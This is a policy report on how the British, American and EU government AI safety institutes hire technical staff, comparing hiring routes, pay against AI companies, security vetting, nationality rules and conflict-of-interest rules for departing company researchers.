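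Research on hiring generally finds that structured interviews and samples of real work predict job performance better than years of education or experience do. A candidate for an evaluation scientist role might be given twenty transcripts from a biology test with a claimed score of 70%, and an hour to work out why the score is misleading, perhaps because the question gave away the answer or the marking scheme rewarded length. A self-taught researcher who has spent two years finding ways to make AI models fail would probably spot this, but someone with a doctorate in a neighbouring field might not.

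Credential requirements exclude self-taught researchers before their skills are tested. The EU AI Office's 2026 call lists skills for its technology specialists and names no particular diploma, but the general rules for contract staff at that level require a university degree or equivalent professional training. In the United States, personnel staff have traditionally compared résumés with the wording of the advert and relied on applicants' ratings of their own expertise. This rewards people who copy the advert and rate themselves as experts. The Chance to Compete Act, which became law in December 2024, pushes agencies towards skills tests and lets subject experts help to run them. The British auditors praised departments that accept relevant experience in place of a degree.

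Filters are useful because experts' time is scarce. If 500 people apply for a post and an expert spends ten minutes on each application, reading them all takes more than 80 hours, or about two working weeks. A short task marked by computer could cut the number of applications to 50 without rejecting people for lacking a degree, and the expert could then read those properly.

Assessors who lack technical skill may turn down a quiet candidate whose work they don't understand, or appoint a fluent one whose work is poor. The risk is greatest for a new team, which has no expert to sit on the panel that chooses its first one. Britain partly avoided this by recruiting well-known professors and company researchers before it hired in bulk, so junior candidates met assessors who could question them closely. A government that can't do the same could borrow a panel member from a university or an allied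 institute, provided that person declares any ties to the applicants.

Take-home coding tests have become harder to interpret because AI models can now complete many of them. UK AISI wants engineers who can supervise AI agents, so banning AI tools from the tests would make little sense. A better check is to have the candidate explain the submitted code to an engineer and change it on the spot.

### Four American routes

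American law also makes competition the rule and then provides several ways round it.

Direct hire is the closest to ordinary recruitment. The US Office of Personnel Management can let an agency hire without ranking applicants when candidates are in severely short supply or the need is critical, though the agency must still advertise the job. The office approved direct hire for several AI-related occupations at the end of 2023.

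Schedule A, one of several lists of exceptions from the competitive service, covers posts for which a normal examination would be impractical. The Office of Personnel Management's *Excepted Service; Consolidated Listing of Schedules A, B, and C Exceptions* (2024) sets out the exceptions for particular agencies under those three schedules. Agencies can also appoint an outsider temporarily as an expert or consultant. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), they can borrow staff from universities and other non-commercial employers.

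| Route | Who can be hired | Time taken | Who pays | Limits on the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | Applicants from any sector, for approved occupations | No reliable figure for AI posts | The agency | None beyond the job description |
| Schedule A | Anyone who fits the terms of the particular exception, including company staff | Three to six months | The agency | Few, though some exceptions set a maximum length |
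| Expert or consultant | Outside specialists, including company staff | Three to six months | The agency | Cannot do work that regular employees already do, manage staff or make final policy decisions |
| IPA assignment | Staff of universities, state and local governments, federal research centres and eligible non-profits, but not of for-profit companies | Three to six months | The agency and the home employer can share the cost | Can do regular agency work, usually for up to two years and at most four |

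The times come from the Institute for Law & AI, which found that even the expedited routes routinely take three to six months. In the earlier example, the candidate with a 5% weekly chance of leaving would have about a 50% chance of still being available after three months and about a 25% chance after six.

Each route suits a different person. A university virologist could come on an IPA assignment, keep a university salary and do the same work as the permanent staff. A researcher at an AI company can't use that route. As a consultant, the researcher could advise on how to test agents, but might not be able to run the tests if the centre's employees already do that. Under Schedule A, the researcher could run the tests, but the agency would have to pay the whole salary. Direct hire makes the most sense for engineers the centre wants to keep.

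A determined agency can sometimes hire a well-known person quickly. Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the US institute within a few months of its creation. But senior officials can give only a few appointments their close attention, and a team also needs rank-and-file engineers.

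An agency can use any of the four routes only if it is allowed to fill the post. On 20 January 2025, President Trump froze federal civilian hiring. He exempted immigration enforcement, national security and public safety, and the personnel office could grant further exemptions. He extended the freeze twice, until mid-October 2025, then replaced it with annual staffing plans and a committee in each agency that must approve new posts. Similar exemptions apply under the new rules.

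A centre that tests whether models can help with weapons has a reasonable claim to the national security exemption. But a manager still has to make that claim and get someone senior to accept it, and the three to six months may only start after that. These controls could explain why the US centre had no vacancies at the end of September 2026, but its flat budget would explain it equally well.

### Reserve lists and contract staff in Brussels

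EPSO, the EU's personnel selection office, runs the competitions that place candidates on the European Commission's reserve lists for permanent officials, though a place on a list does not guarantee a job. A competition often takes about a year, and departments may not look at the list until some time later.

The European Commission's AI Office is looking for contract staff to expand its enforcement team in 2027. The Commission asked candidates to register in the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO) database and fill in a separate form by 8 September 2026. Candidates also need a working knowledge of a second EU language. The Commission keeps the forms and searches them whenever a post becomes vacant. The best matches may then have to take EPSO's multiple-choice tests, an interview, or both, but passing does not guarantee a job offer.

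One call can serve about 40 posts, which is efficient for the employer, but candidates have to apply in September for a job that may come up the following summer, if there is still money for it. The multiple-choice tests are for contract staff across the EU institutions, so the employer has to judge AI skill mostly in the interview.

The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to six years in total, which is plenty of time to build expertise. But a researcher deciding whether to move to Brussels will probably pay more attention to the first year. UK AISI's exceptional appointments last two years from the start.

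The AI Office has hired some strong people. It took on 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and its safety unit attracted researchers from Oxford, Google and UK AISI. But Transformer reported that hiring took several months and that, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, some candidates accepted other jobs in the meantime. Political pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities slowed hiring further. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thought this balancing was an unspoken preference and not a rule, which may make it harder to deal with because there is no formal way to request an exemption.

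### Two long vacancies

The AI Office was slowest to fill two of its most important technical posts, the head of the safety unit and the lead scientific adviser. Petropoulos and Reddel reported that both were empty more than 100 days into the office's existence. The Commission advertised the adviser's post in November and December 2024. Kroet reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that it had received dozens of applications but appointed nobody by May 2025. Both posts were still vacant in about September 2025, according to Transformer.

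The adviser's post therefore remained vacant for at least nine months after applications closed, and the safety unit had no head for at least the office's first year. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, while both posts were vacant.

Given the number of applications, the delay seems to have had more to do with choosing a candidate than with attracting applicants. The Commission told Kroet that it would prefer someone from a European country, and it had reason to be careful about nationality. In 2023 it chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist. EU rules allow such an appointment, but she withdrew after a backlash that included criticism from President Macron.

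Petropoulos and Reddel were more worried that the Commission would pick one of its own officials. They argued that it was very unlikely to have already employed a suitable scientist, and that an adviser without scientific standing would struggle to attract other scientists. They seem to be right about this post. An internal candidate could have started sooner and would have known how to get a decision through the Commission, but a deputy can supply that knowledge much more easily than scientific judgement. The vacancies probably also made it harder to hire good junior staff, because these are the two people one would most want on the interview panels.

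### Exceptions and public trust

The power to appoint scientists without competition can also be used to appoint political allies. *Appointments row* (Brecknell, 2024) reports that Britain's new Labour government was accused of cronyism in the summer of 2024 over a handful of senior civil servants with links to the party. One of the disputed appointments was a director general in the science department (DSIT). DSIT's *Response* to a request for details lists that post in the same table as technical staff for the AI institute, and its application to the regulator relied on the category of temporary appointments, which the institute also uses.

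The regulator asked departments about all 550 exceptions they had made on their own authority that July and August, about half the usual number. It was "largely satisfied" with how departments had handled them, but found that a few had not explained why they could not run a competition, or had asked for the full two years without saying why. In a follow-up that began in December 2025, it judged that only about half of the organisations had fully adopted its recommendations.

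In 2024–25, the regulator turned down eight of the 461 requests for exceptions that need its approval, or less than 2%, and cut back another 32. This could mean that departments submit only good cases or that the regulator is lenient, but the figures don't show which.

AI safety is a small field in which many people have studied together, worked for the same few companies or taken money from the same funders. Besides the risk of patronage, a team that hires quickly through people it knows may end up with staff who share the same assumptions about which risks are serious. Good researchers whom nobody on the team has met won't get the chance to challenge those assumptions. This is why the regulator wants departments to search as openly as they can, even when they are allowed to hire without a competition.

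Some jobs would go unfilled without exceptions to open competition. The regulator gives the example of a department that needed a systems engineer who could safely run untrusted code. Nobody on its staff had the skill, and it could not match industry pay, so it brought someone in for a short period. Even open competition often selects insiders. Independent commissioners chaired 166 competitions for senior posts in 2024–25, and 74% of the people appointed were already civil servants. Insiders may have been better qualified for many of these jobs, but they also have the advantage of knowing the application process.

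In the United States, job security after appointment is also a concern. In June 2026 the Trump administration removed job protections from about 8,000 civil servants in a new category called Schedule Policy/Career. The administration said the category was for posts that shape policy, but the Partnership for Public Service's *Undermining independence and eroding transparency* found job adverts that seemed to include electronics engineers as well. A tester hired into such a post entirely on merit could still lose the job over an unwelcome result. An American version of class approvals would therefore need to protect the people appointed through it, as well as control how they are appointed.

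Most of the steps that make competition fair take little time. Within a few weeks, a team can advertise publicly, give every serious applicant the same test, have an outside expert mark the best answers, and publish the reasons for any exception. Most of the delay comes from long forms, fixed application windows and repeated approvals, which do much less to prevent favouritism. Britain's class approvals keep roughly the steps that matter for fairness, at least on paper, and the two-year limit restricts how long a bad appointment can last.

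The case for full competition is stronger for leaders than for engineers. Leadership posts are the most tempting to give to an ally, and the people who hold them choose many of the other staff. The UK's AI Security Institute seems to accept this, since it publicly advertised its *Director AISI* vacancy in 2026. The long vacancies in Brussels suggest that such a competition also needs a firm deadline. For junior posts, the Cabinet Office may have to improve its own recruitment before it can supervise the institute's exceptions well, since the regulator's 2024–25 audit rated it "needs improvement" and the science department "fair".

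## Pay and competition with AI companies

Governments set salaries for these roles under rules written for thousands of other officials, and the British institute has found more flexibility in those rules than the other two employers. A mid-career research engineer could probably take home two to three times as much at a leading AI company. That gap is large, but far smaller than headlines about nine-figure offers suggest. Pay also may not be the main reason governments struggle to hire, though officials tend to assume it is.

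### How each government sets pay

UK AISI pays its technical staff a civil service base salary plus a "technical allowance". The advert for its *Misuse Red Team* closed at the end of September 2026 and lists pay at five levels. The institute also contributes 28.97% of base salary, excluding the allowance, to a pension. The last column uses that rate.

| Level | Base | Allowance | Total salary | Employer pension payment |
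|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,600 |

Staff receive the allowance in the same payslip as their base salary and can spend it as they like. The split presumably lets the institute keep researchers on the ordinary pay scale for their grade while paying them nearly double that scale at most levels.

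When base pay rises, the allowance shrinks by the same amount, so total pay stays the same. A copy of an April 2025 advert on the job site Jobijoba lists a Level 3 base of £35,720, which is £4,130 less than now, but the same total of £65,000 to £75,000. The higher base has added only about £1,200 a year in pension payments. Individual researchers may have moved up a level since then, but inflation has reduced the value of the Level 3 band.

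Most American civil servants are paid on the General Schedule, which has 15 grades of ten steps each, plus a payment for local living costs. The highest base rate for 2026 is $164,301, according to NIST's *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* (2026). Washington's local payment of 33.94% would raise that to about $220,000, but the law caps it at $197,200, the rate for a tier of senior appointees. The top five steps of grade 15 therefore all have the same salary in the Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* (2026).

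NIST uses its own broad pay bands. Band IV for scientists and engineers runs from $121,785 to $187,093 in Washington, according to NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System* (2026). It spans two General Schedule grades, so a manager has more room to offer a strong engineer a good starting salary. Band V starts at $169,279 and ends at the same $197,200 ceiling. Its supervisory range starts and ends at $197,200, so an expert already at the ceiling gets no raise for managing a team.

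The US centre used both bands in February 2026. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) advertised a post at $121,785 to $197,200. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, for an earlier vacancy, gave a single pay range for Washington and San Francisco, so a researcher living near the big AI companies would have had the same maximum salary as one in Washington.

Agencies have some ways to pay more than the $197,200 salary ceiling. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, explains that they can pay bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with the personnel office's approval. Total pay still could not exceed $250,600 in 2025, a limit that an engineer at the salary ceiling would almost reach with a 25% bonus. Going higher would require the personnel office to extend "critical position pay"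 to AI posts, or Congress to copy a scheme that lets the Pentagon pay a limited number of experts outside the normal range. The think tank wants each agency to be able to hire up to 20 AI experts on similar terms.

The European Commission pays contract staff according to their function group and their grade within it, which depends mainly on experience. The AI Office's technology specialists are in group IV, the highest, and its paralegals are in group III. The same pay scales cover contract staff across the EU institutions, so the AI Office can't raise them for engineers alone. Its 2026 call gives no salaries, and the best available figures are from autumn 2025, when Transformer found recent job postings at $55,000 to $120,000. EU staff pay a fairly low EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax, and those who move to Belgium for the job normally get an expatriation allowance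 of 16% of basic salary.

### What AI companies pay

Anthropic is a useful comparison because it hires research engineers in London and publishes their pay. One of its adverts asks for significant software engineering experience and offers £250,000 to £270,000 plus equity (shares in the company).

The company work closest to UK AISI's is alignment research. A February listing of Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) gave the same £250,000 to £270,000. By June, a copy of Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* gave £260,000 to £370,000. Both are reposts on other job sites, and the second may cover more senior people, so they are weak evidence that the top of the range rose by £100,000 in four months. But they suggest the gap with UK AISI is not closing, since the institute's pay totals did not change between its June and September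 adverts.

Top salaries seem to be higher for work on making models more capable. Anthropic offers £250,000 to £435,000 for a London job training models, and another of its London adverts, copied on Built In as *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling*, offers up to £630,000. The minimum salary hardly varies between these jobs, so it is a reasonable guide to what an ordinary research engineer could get.

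All of these adverts come from one company that pays very well. Candidates from universities or small charities may have no such offer, and UK AISI's salary could be a raise for them.

The America First Policy Institute cites a report that Meta offered recruits for its superintelligence team as much as $1.5 billion, about 17 years of UK AISI's budget. No government will match such offers, but governments don't need to, because very few people get them and a testing team needs dozens of engineers who can build a reliable experiment.

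### One engineer in three cities

Consider a single research engineer with several years' experience and no children, choosing between government and a company in 2026. The comparison depends on these assumptions:

- In London, the engineer joins UK AISI in the middle of Level 4, on £90,000. The AI Security Institute expected to fill one of its 2026 research posts at that level, or at Level 5 for an exceptional candidate.
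- In Washington, the engineer joins the US centre in the middle of NIST's band IV and lives in the city.
- In Brussels, the engineer earns the middle of Transformer's range, pays 10% in EU tax and gets no expatriation allowance. The 10% is a guess.
- The company in London pays £260,000, the bottom of the June range for alignment work. The Brussels engineer would have to move there to take the same job.
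- The company in Washington pays $500,000. The America First Policy Institute gives this as the level that median software engineers at AI companies exceed, using Levels.fyi, a site where employees report their own pay. It presumably includes equity, which the calculation taxes like salary.
- Take-home pay is what remains after income tax and social security contributions at standard 2026 rates, before the engineer's own pension payments. The American pension figure counts only the 5% of salary that the government adds to a savings plan for staff who save as much themselves.
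- One pound is worth $1.33.

| | London | Washington | Brussels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government salary | $120,000 | $154,000 | $87,500 |
| Part of it paid as an allowance | $57,000 | None | None counted |
| Employer pension payment | $18,000 | $8,000 | Not counted |
| Government take-home pay | $84,000 | $107,000 | $79,000 |
| Company pay | $347,000 plus equity | $500,000 including equity | $347,000 plus equity, in London |
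| Company take-home pay | $199,000 | $299,000 | $199,000 |
| Company pay as a multiple, before tax | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Company pay as a multiple, after tax | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

Because the higher salary is taxed more heavily, tax narrows the gap everywhere, and most in Brussels. Equity widens it again. If shares added £100,000 a year to the London offer, the after-tax multiple would rise from 2.4 to 3.2. But shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and they may have lost value by the time the engineer can sell them. The engineer may also have to give up the shares to work in government, because holding them is a conflict of interest.

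Counting the British pension as salary reduces the London multiple before tax from 2.9 to 2.5. The traditional American pension may be worth much less to someone on a short appointment, since federal staff normally need five years' service to qualify. NIST advertised a cyber post at the US centre that could be extended to four years at most without another competition.

Take-home pay in Brussels is only about 6% below London's, even though the Brussels salary is by far the lowest before tax. With the expatriation allowance, take-home pay in Brussels would probably be higher than in London.

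### Is pay the main obstacle?

Officials usually say that competing with AI companies on pay is a serious problem. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Congress in July 2026 that recruiting for government is difficult, and that recruiting testers who could easily earn more in the private sector is harder still. He wanted an organisation that could bring in talented people for "tours of duty", FedScoop reported. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the AI Office's salaries would be good in almost any other field but don't compete in AI.

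These are informed opinions, but Kratsios was answering a question about whether the US centre needed more money, and neither man gave figures for candidates who had refused an offer. The "severe shortage of candidates" mentioned in the US centre's adverts is the legal wording that allows an agency to use direct hire, so it is not necessarily based on data.

Comparing the governments gives some reason to doubt that pay matters most. The US centre pays a mid-career engineer more than UK AISI does, in both salary and take-home pay, yet it has far fewer staff. American companies also pay more, so the centre faces a somewhat larger pay gap than UK AISI does, but not one large enough to explain a team several times smaller. The centre's flat budget and the controls on federal hiring are better explanations. At least two people moved from the EU AI Office to UK AISI in 2025, according to Transformer,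 and at mid-career level they would have gained little in take-home pay. However, two people are a small sample, and they may have taken senior posts.

European officials also have hiring problems that higher pay would not solve. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of AI experts with European nationality is very small, and that those who stay in Europe often prefer cities such as London or Paris to Brussels. She did say that higher pay is one reason many leave for the United States. The AI Office also loses candidates because it hires slowly, and those candidates had presumably seen the salary and applied anyway.

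The AI Security Institute's careers page quotes two of its former leaders on the appeal of the work. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist, found it motivating to do technical work alongside policy experts and civil servants. Yarin Gal, a former research director, liked being "at the centre of the action where true impact can be made". Neither mentioned money, but the institute chose these quotations to advertise jobs, and careers pages don't quote people who turned the job down.

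A sense of mission is not unique to government either. Anthropic asks its applicants to care about the impacts of AI, so an engineer who wants to make AI safer can work there for more than twice the take-home pay. Government has to offer something a company can't. UK AISI's best offer is probably access to models from several competing developers, since company researchers mostly see their employer's own. That access depends on developers continuing to share their models, which they briefly stopped doing in September. The institute also offers a direct route to the prime minister's office and the freedom to pursue research that will never become a product.

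There seem to be no public surveys of people who turned down these jobs, or public exit interviews with people who left them. The America First Policy Institute cites a survey of the federal workforce in general, in which only 47% of respondents thought their workplaces recognised differences in performance in a meaningful way. It also notes that in 2018, before the current boom in AI pay, government technology specialists over 60 outnumbered those under 30 by four to one. Both figures suggest that higher salaries alone would not solve agencies' problems attracting technical people.

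Interest in temporary government work seems strong. The US Tech Force, a federal programme announced in December 2025, aims to place about 1,000 technologists in agencies for one or two years. It received over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, according to the America First Policy Institute. Registering interest takes little effort, and probably few of those people could test a frontier model. Still, the response suggests that many people with technical skills would consider working for federal pay.

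Kratsios's tours of duty make sense partly because they limit how much pay a recruit gives up. On the assumptions above, two years at UK AISI would cost the engineer about £174,000 after tax, and two years at the US centre about $385,000. Someone who has spent several years at an AI company may be able to afford that once, but not for a whole career. Someone with children or heavy debts may not be able to afford it at all. Short tours also leave posts empty between recruits, about 16% of the time if each tour lasts 24 months and a replacement takes another four and a half months to arrive.

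Pay is probably the main obstacle to hiring people who already work at frontier companies. For the rest of a team, hiring speed, the number of posts and nationality rules seem to matter at least as much. A government could test this with little effort by recording how many offers it makes, how many candidates refuse, and where they go instead.

### The dispute over special pay

Paying AI specialists more than other officials can cause resentment. Suppose a policy adviser and a research engineer at UK AISI write a report together. Both have a base salary of £47,355, but the engineer's total pay is £90,000. If the adviser gets only the base, they could reasonably resent earning about half as much, especially since they may be the person who makes the minister understand the report. In Washington, a specialist's superiors could resent it too, since anyone paid more than $250,600 in 2025 would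 have earned more than a cabinet secretary.

Supporters of special pay can answer that the difference reflects what the engineer could earn elsewhere, not whose work matters more. The adviser is unlikely to have an offer of £260,000. Without the allowance, the institute might have to leave the post empty or hire a contractor, often at a higher price and with less control over the work. UK AISI also publishes its pay bands, so colleagues can at least see that managers are not setting salaries to favour friends. There is no public evidence on how much resentment the allowance has caused. The case for the allowance would be stronger if the institute tied it to scarce skills instead of technical job titles, because a programme manager who understands both AI and biology may be harder to replace than a software engineer.

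A second objection is that a few stars may cost as much as a much larger team. This objection hardly applies within UK AISI's current pay bands. Counting salary and pension, a Level 7 researcher costs about £167,000 and a Level 4 engineer about £104,000, so one of the most senior people costs as much as 1.6 engineers. The objection would become serious if the institute tried to match the top of companies' pay ranges. A salary of £370,000 plus the same pension would cost nearly as much as four Level 4 engineers, and a salary of £630,000 plus that pension would cost as much as six.

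A respected scientist can attract junior staff and spot a flawed experiment before the team wastes a month on it. Without such a leader, six competent engineers might do the wrong work. This is a good reason to pay a handful of leaders well. The case for paying that much for a tenth or twentieth top scientist is much weaker, because model releases overlap and one brilliant person can't test three models at once.

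Governments would probably get more from raising pay in the middle. Increasing the allowance by £40,000 for each of 100 technical staff at UK AISI would cost about £4 million a year before payroll tax, or 6% of the institute's budget. The engineer in the comparison would then earn £130,000, half the company's offer instead of about a third. Nobody knows how many more candidates would accept at that salary, but the institute could try it on one hard-to-fill role first. The US centre has much less freedom to try this, because many of its engineers would soon reach a pay cap that only a special exemption or Congress can lift.

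## Security clearance, citizenship and conflicts of interest

Better pay only helps a government recruit people it is allowed to employ. It can't hire some very good candidates because of their citizenship, or because they own shares in a company whose models they would be testing. Others can take the job but have to wait months before they can read classified reports.

### What vetting is for

A security clearance is official permission to see classified information. Before granting one, a government investigates how likely someone is to leak secrets, sell them or give them up under pressure. People without clearance can test an unreleased AI model, because it is a company secret rather than a state secret. The British institute does not require vetting for every role, according to AISI's *Careers*. But testers need clearance to learn what the intelligence services know about likely attackers,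 or to work on the secret cyber threshold that Executive Order 14409 calls for.

The American clearance process has three phases, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. The candidate first fills in a long questionnaire. Investigators then check records and interview the candidate, along with relatives, friends, neighbours and past colleagues. Finally, an adjudicator decides whether anything they found is serious enough to justify refusing clearance. Automated record checks continue after the person starts work.

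In Britain, every civil servant has a baseline check of identity, right to work, employment history and criminal record. The government's *National security vetting* guidance describes three main levels above that. The residence periods below are those AISI gives applicants. The target times come from *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting*, by the NAO, Britain's public spending watchdog, and the vetting service aims to meet them in 85% of cases.

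| Level | Access | Main checks | Recent UK residence usually needed | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Terrorist Check | Material of value to terrorists, some sensitive sites | Questionnaire, full criminal record, Security Service records | 2 years or more | 25 days |
| Security Check | SECRET material regularly, TOP SECRET occasionally under supervision | The same, plus credit and financial history | 2 years or more | 25 days |
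| Developed Vetting | TOP SECRET material regularly | The same, plus a full review of finances and interviews with the candidate and referees | 10 years or more | 95 days |

According to the British government's *Vetting explained*, vetting officers ask about things a candidate keeps private only to find out whether someone could use them against the candidate. A large debt that the candidate's family knows about and is paying off may therefore worry the officers less than a small secret one.

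### How long clearance takes

In the United States, a Secret clearance usually takes several months, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A Top Secret clearance with access to "sensitive compartmented information", which agencies keep under separate controls, takes at least six months and often a year or more.

Official figures are somewhat lower, partly because they leave out the slowest cases. The first and last rows below come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting. These two rows include some posts that need no clearance. The middle row comes from the trade news site ClearanceJobs and covers defence contractors' staff.

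| | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Whole process, fastest 90% of cases, January to March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days |
| Whole process, average of all contractor cases, reported in September 2026 | 197 days | 243 days |
| Preliminary decision that lets someone start work, April to June 2026 | 11 days | 24 days |

The council's targets for the first row are 40 and 75 days. For contractors' Top Secret cases, investigation averaged 97 days and adjudication 126, so hiring more investigators would shorten only part of the wait.

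All US figures on security clearance times are somewhat suspect. The Government Accountability Office found that 86% of the timeliness data it analysed for 2024 were inaccurate, a third by 20% or more. Officials say they have since corrected the main error, which had made the process look faster than it was.

About 80% of people can start work after a preliminary decision, without waiting for the final one, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), although only about half of agencies had supplied data. Starting work does not in itself give them access to classified information. An interim clearance can bring classified work forward by several months, but experts told the Institute for Law & AI that some agencies restrict people who hold one so heavily that it is of little use. A new evaluator might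 therefore spend the first six months on unclassified tests, which are still useful work at a testing centre.

Moving between agencies can cause another delay. The new agency is supposed to accept an existing clearance, but doing so can take weeks or months because agencies interpret the standards differently. This is a problem for a small centre that relies on other departments for its weapons experts.

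Two of the four officials who lead the council, Jay Clayton and Scott Kupor, also help run the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton sets vetting policy for national security staff, and Kupor sets it for other federal staff. They are unusually well placed to speed up clearances for AI specialists if they decide to prioritize this.

The British vetting service missed its targets from 2021 until at least the watchdog's 2023 report. Jarvis (2025), the responsible minister, told Parliament in *United Kingdom Security Vetting* that the service was now meeting them at every level. A few months later, in *Defence*, Jarvis (2026) declined to publish detailed performance data. A service can meet an 85% target while the other 15% of cases take a very long time. Researchers who have lived in several countries are probably more likely than most applicants to be in that 15%.

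Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the leading model changed about every seven weeks between February 2024 and June 2026. At that pace, the lead changes three or four times during a clearance that takes 26 weeks. If a post involves only classified work, the team has to test those models without its new specialist.

Despite this calculation, the specialist's knowledge may still be current on arrival. Most candidates keep working elsewhere while they wait, often with the newest models, and the ability to design a fair experiment lasts much longer than seven weeks. A new leading model may also be only slightly better than the one it replaced. The delay does the most harm to people who leave a company first and then wait, because they lose touch with unpublished work.

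### Past drug use

Current illegal drug use rules out an American clearance. Past use is a matter of judgement. Agencies all work from the same national guidelines, but experts told the Institute for Law & AI that some show almost no tolerance while others discount drug use from several years ago. Candidates therefore can't be sure how an agency will treat their past use. If, for example, one agency looked back three years and another looked back seven, the first might clear a researcher who last took psychedelic mushrooms four years ago and the second might not.

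An agency can sometimes waive a problem that would otherwise block a clearance, if its officials decide that they need a particular person for a critical task or that other circumstances make the risk acceptable. The Institute's interviewees described these waivers as ad hoc, without consistent standards between agencies or even within one. A waiver is also likely to lengthen the wait for a clearance.

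Officials have reason to be cautious, since someone who broke drug laws may also be careless with security rules, and a secret habit could be used for blackmail. Both arguments are weaker for marijuana, which most states now allow in some form, than for drugs that remain illegal everywhere. The Institute recommends shorter look-back periods and wider use of waivers for critical experts who pose little risk. Publishing the look-back period would also help, because some people who would pass probably never apply. For candidates, lying about past use on the form is usually a worse problem than the use itself.

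### Nationality rules

The three main employers have different rules on nationality. The US centre employs only American citizens, according to NIST. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsors visas, but its other staff must meet the ordinary civil service rules. Those eligible include Commonwealth citizens, people with permission to stay in Britain indefinitely, and EU citizens with settled status. The European Commission requires the AI Office's new contract staff to be citizens of an EU country.

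Here is how the rules would apply to five people who each hold one passport and have no settled status in Britain.

| Candidate | US centre | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| American research engineer | Yes | Yes | No |
| American policy adviser | Yes | No | No |
| Canadian policy adviser | No | Yes | No |
| French research engineer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indian research engineer with a new American doctorate | No | Yes | No |

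The last candidate is a fairly typical graduate. The Institute for Law & AI cites a White House report that non-US citizens earned 59% of the AI-related doctorates awarded by American universities in 2022. Of every 100 such graduates, the US centre could consider 41. UK AISI could consider nearly all of them for technical posts. The AI Office could consider only those with EU citizenship, and their share can't be calculated from this figure.

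The figure is an imperfect guide to the whole workforce because it covers only one year's new graduates in one country, some of whom will later become citizens, and many good evaluators have no doctorate. It also doesn't show how much of Britain's or Europe's AI workforce comes from abroad. But it suggests that the American rule excludes a large part of the local talent before anyone assesses skill.

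The main argument for that rule is that only citizens can hold a normal American clearance. A centre with 20 staff may want all of them able to join a classified project at short notice. But much of its testing isn't classified, and non-citizens can sometimes get limited access to classified material. Federal rules also let agencies appoint non-citizens to some posts if they can't find a qualified citizen. The centre could probably reserve a few unclassified research posts for permanent residents without much added risk, although the administration has shown little interest in doing so.

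Britain's open rule is less open than it first appears, because vetting still requires a period of residence. An engineer who moves from Bangalore to London can start testing models, but will usually need two years in the country to qualify for a Security Check. A newcomer on one of the institute's 24-month appointments might not become eligible for clearance until the month the job ends. Because the vetting requirement is based on residence, a British researcher who has spent the past decade in San Francisco could have the same problem.

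UK AISI can partly solve this by having uncleared researchers build and run the tests while cleared colleagues compare the results with intelligence about attackers. But the people who know a test best then can't see the evidence that would show whether it measures the right thing.

### What happens to company shares

A conflict of interest is a financial or career tie that could bias an official's decisions. American conflict-of-interest rules are detailed, and some carry criminal penalties. A researcher might leave a private AI company with $600,000 of shares and $300,000 of unvested stock units, which she doesn't fully own yet, and want a regular post testing new models at the US centre. The Institute for Law & AI sets out most of the rules she would face.

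All $900,000 counts under the conflict-of-interest rules, and so do her husband's holdings. The rules cover shares, options, restricted stock units and several similar forms of pay. A conflict can arise as soon as someone receives such an interest, even before it vests.

She then has to work out which tasks she can't do while she holds the shares. Criminal law bars her from taking a substantial personal part in any "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect her finances. Testing her old company's next model would very likely be barred, since a bad result could delay the launch and lower the value of her shares. Testing its closest rival's model might be barred too. Research on general testing methods is probably allowed.

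The simplest solution is for her to sell her shares, which officials call divestment. Federal tax law lets regular employees postpone tax on the gain if they must sell to remove a conflict and they reinvest in approved assets. But her shares are in a private company, so she may have to wait until it arranges a sale. Unvested units normally lapse when an employee leaves. The company could let hers vest early, but that could break the rule against regular officials accepting outside pay for their government work. She might therefore give up $300,000 in addition to taking a lower salary.

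Until she sells, she has to recuse herself from the affected work. If the centre tests 20 models a year and her old company makes five of them, she can help with 15 at most, and fewer if the ethics lawyers extend the recusal to its rivals. A large team can work around that, but a small one may have hired her because she understands those five models. Her agency could ask for a waiver, which officials consider case by case, or set up an information barrier so that she never sees the results.

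The rules apply again when she leaves. Once she starts negotiating with a company for a job, its financial interests count as hers, and she has to stop working on matters that affect it. After leaving, she may never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter she played a substantial part in. She could join the company whose model she tested and do research there, but she couldn't argue with the centre about that test on the company's behalf. Lawyers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology interpret the rule more strictly, telling staff that they can't work on the same matter at all when they return. This advice could deter university scientists from serving.

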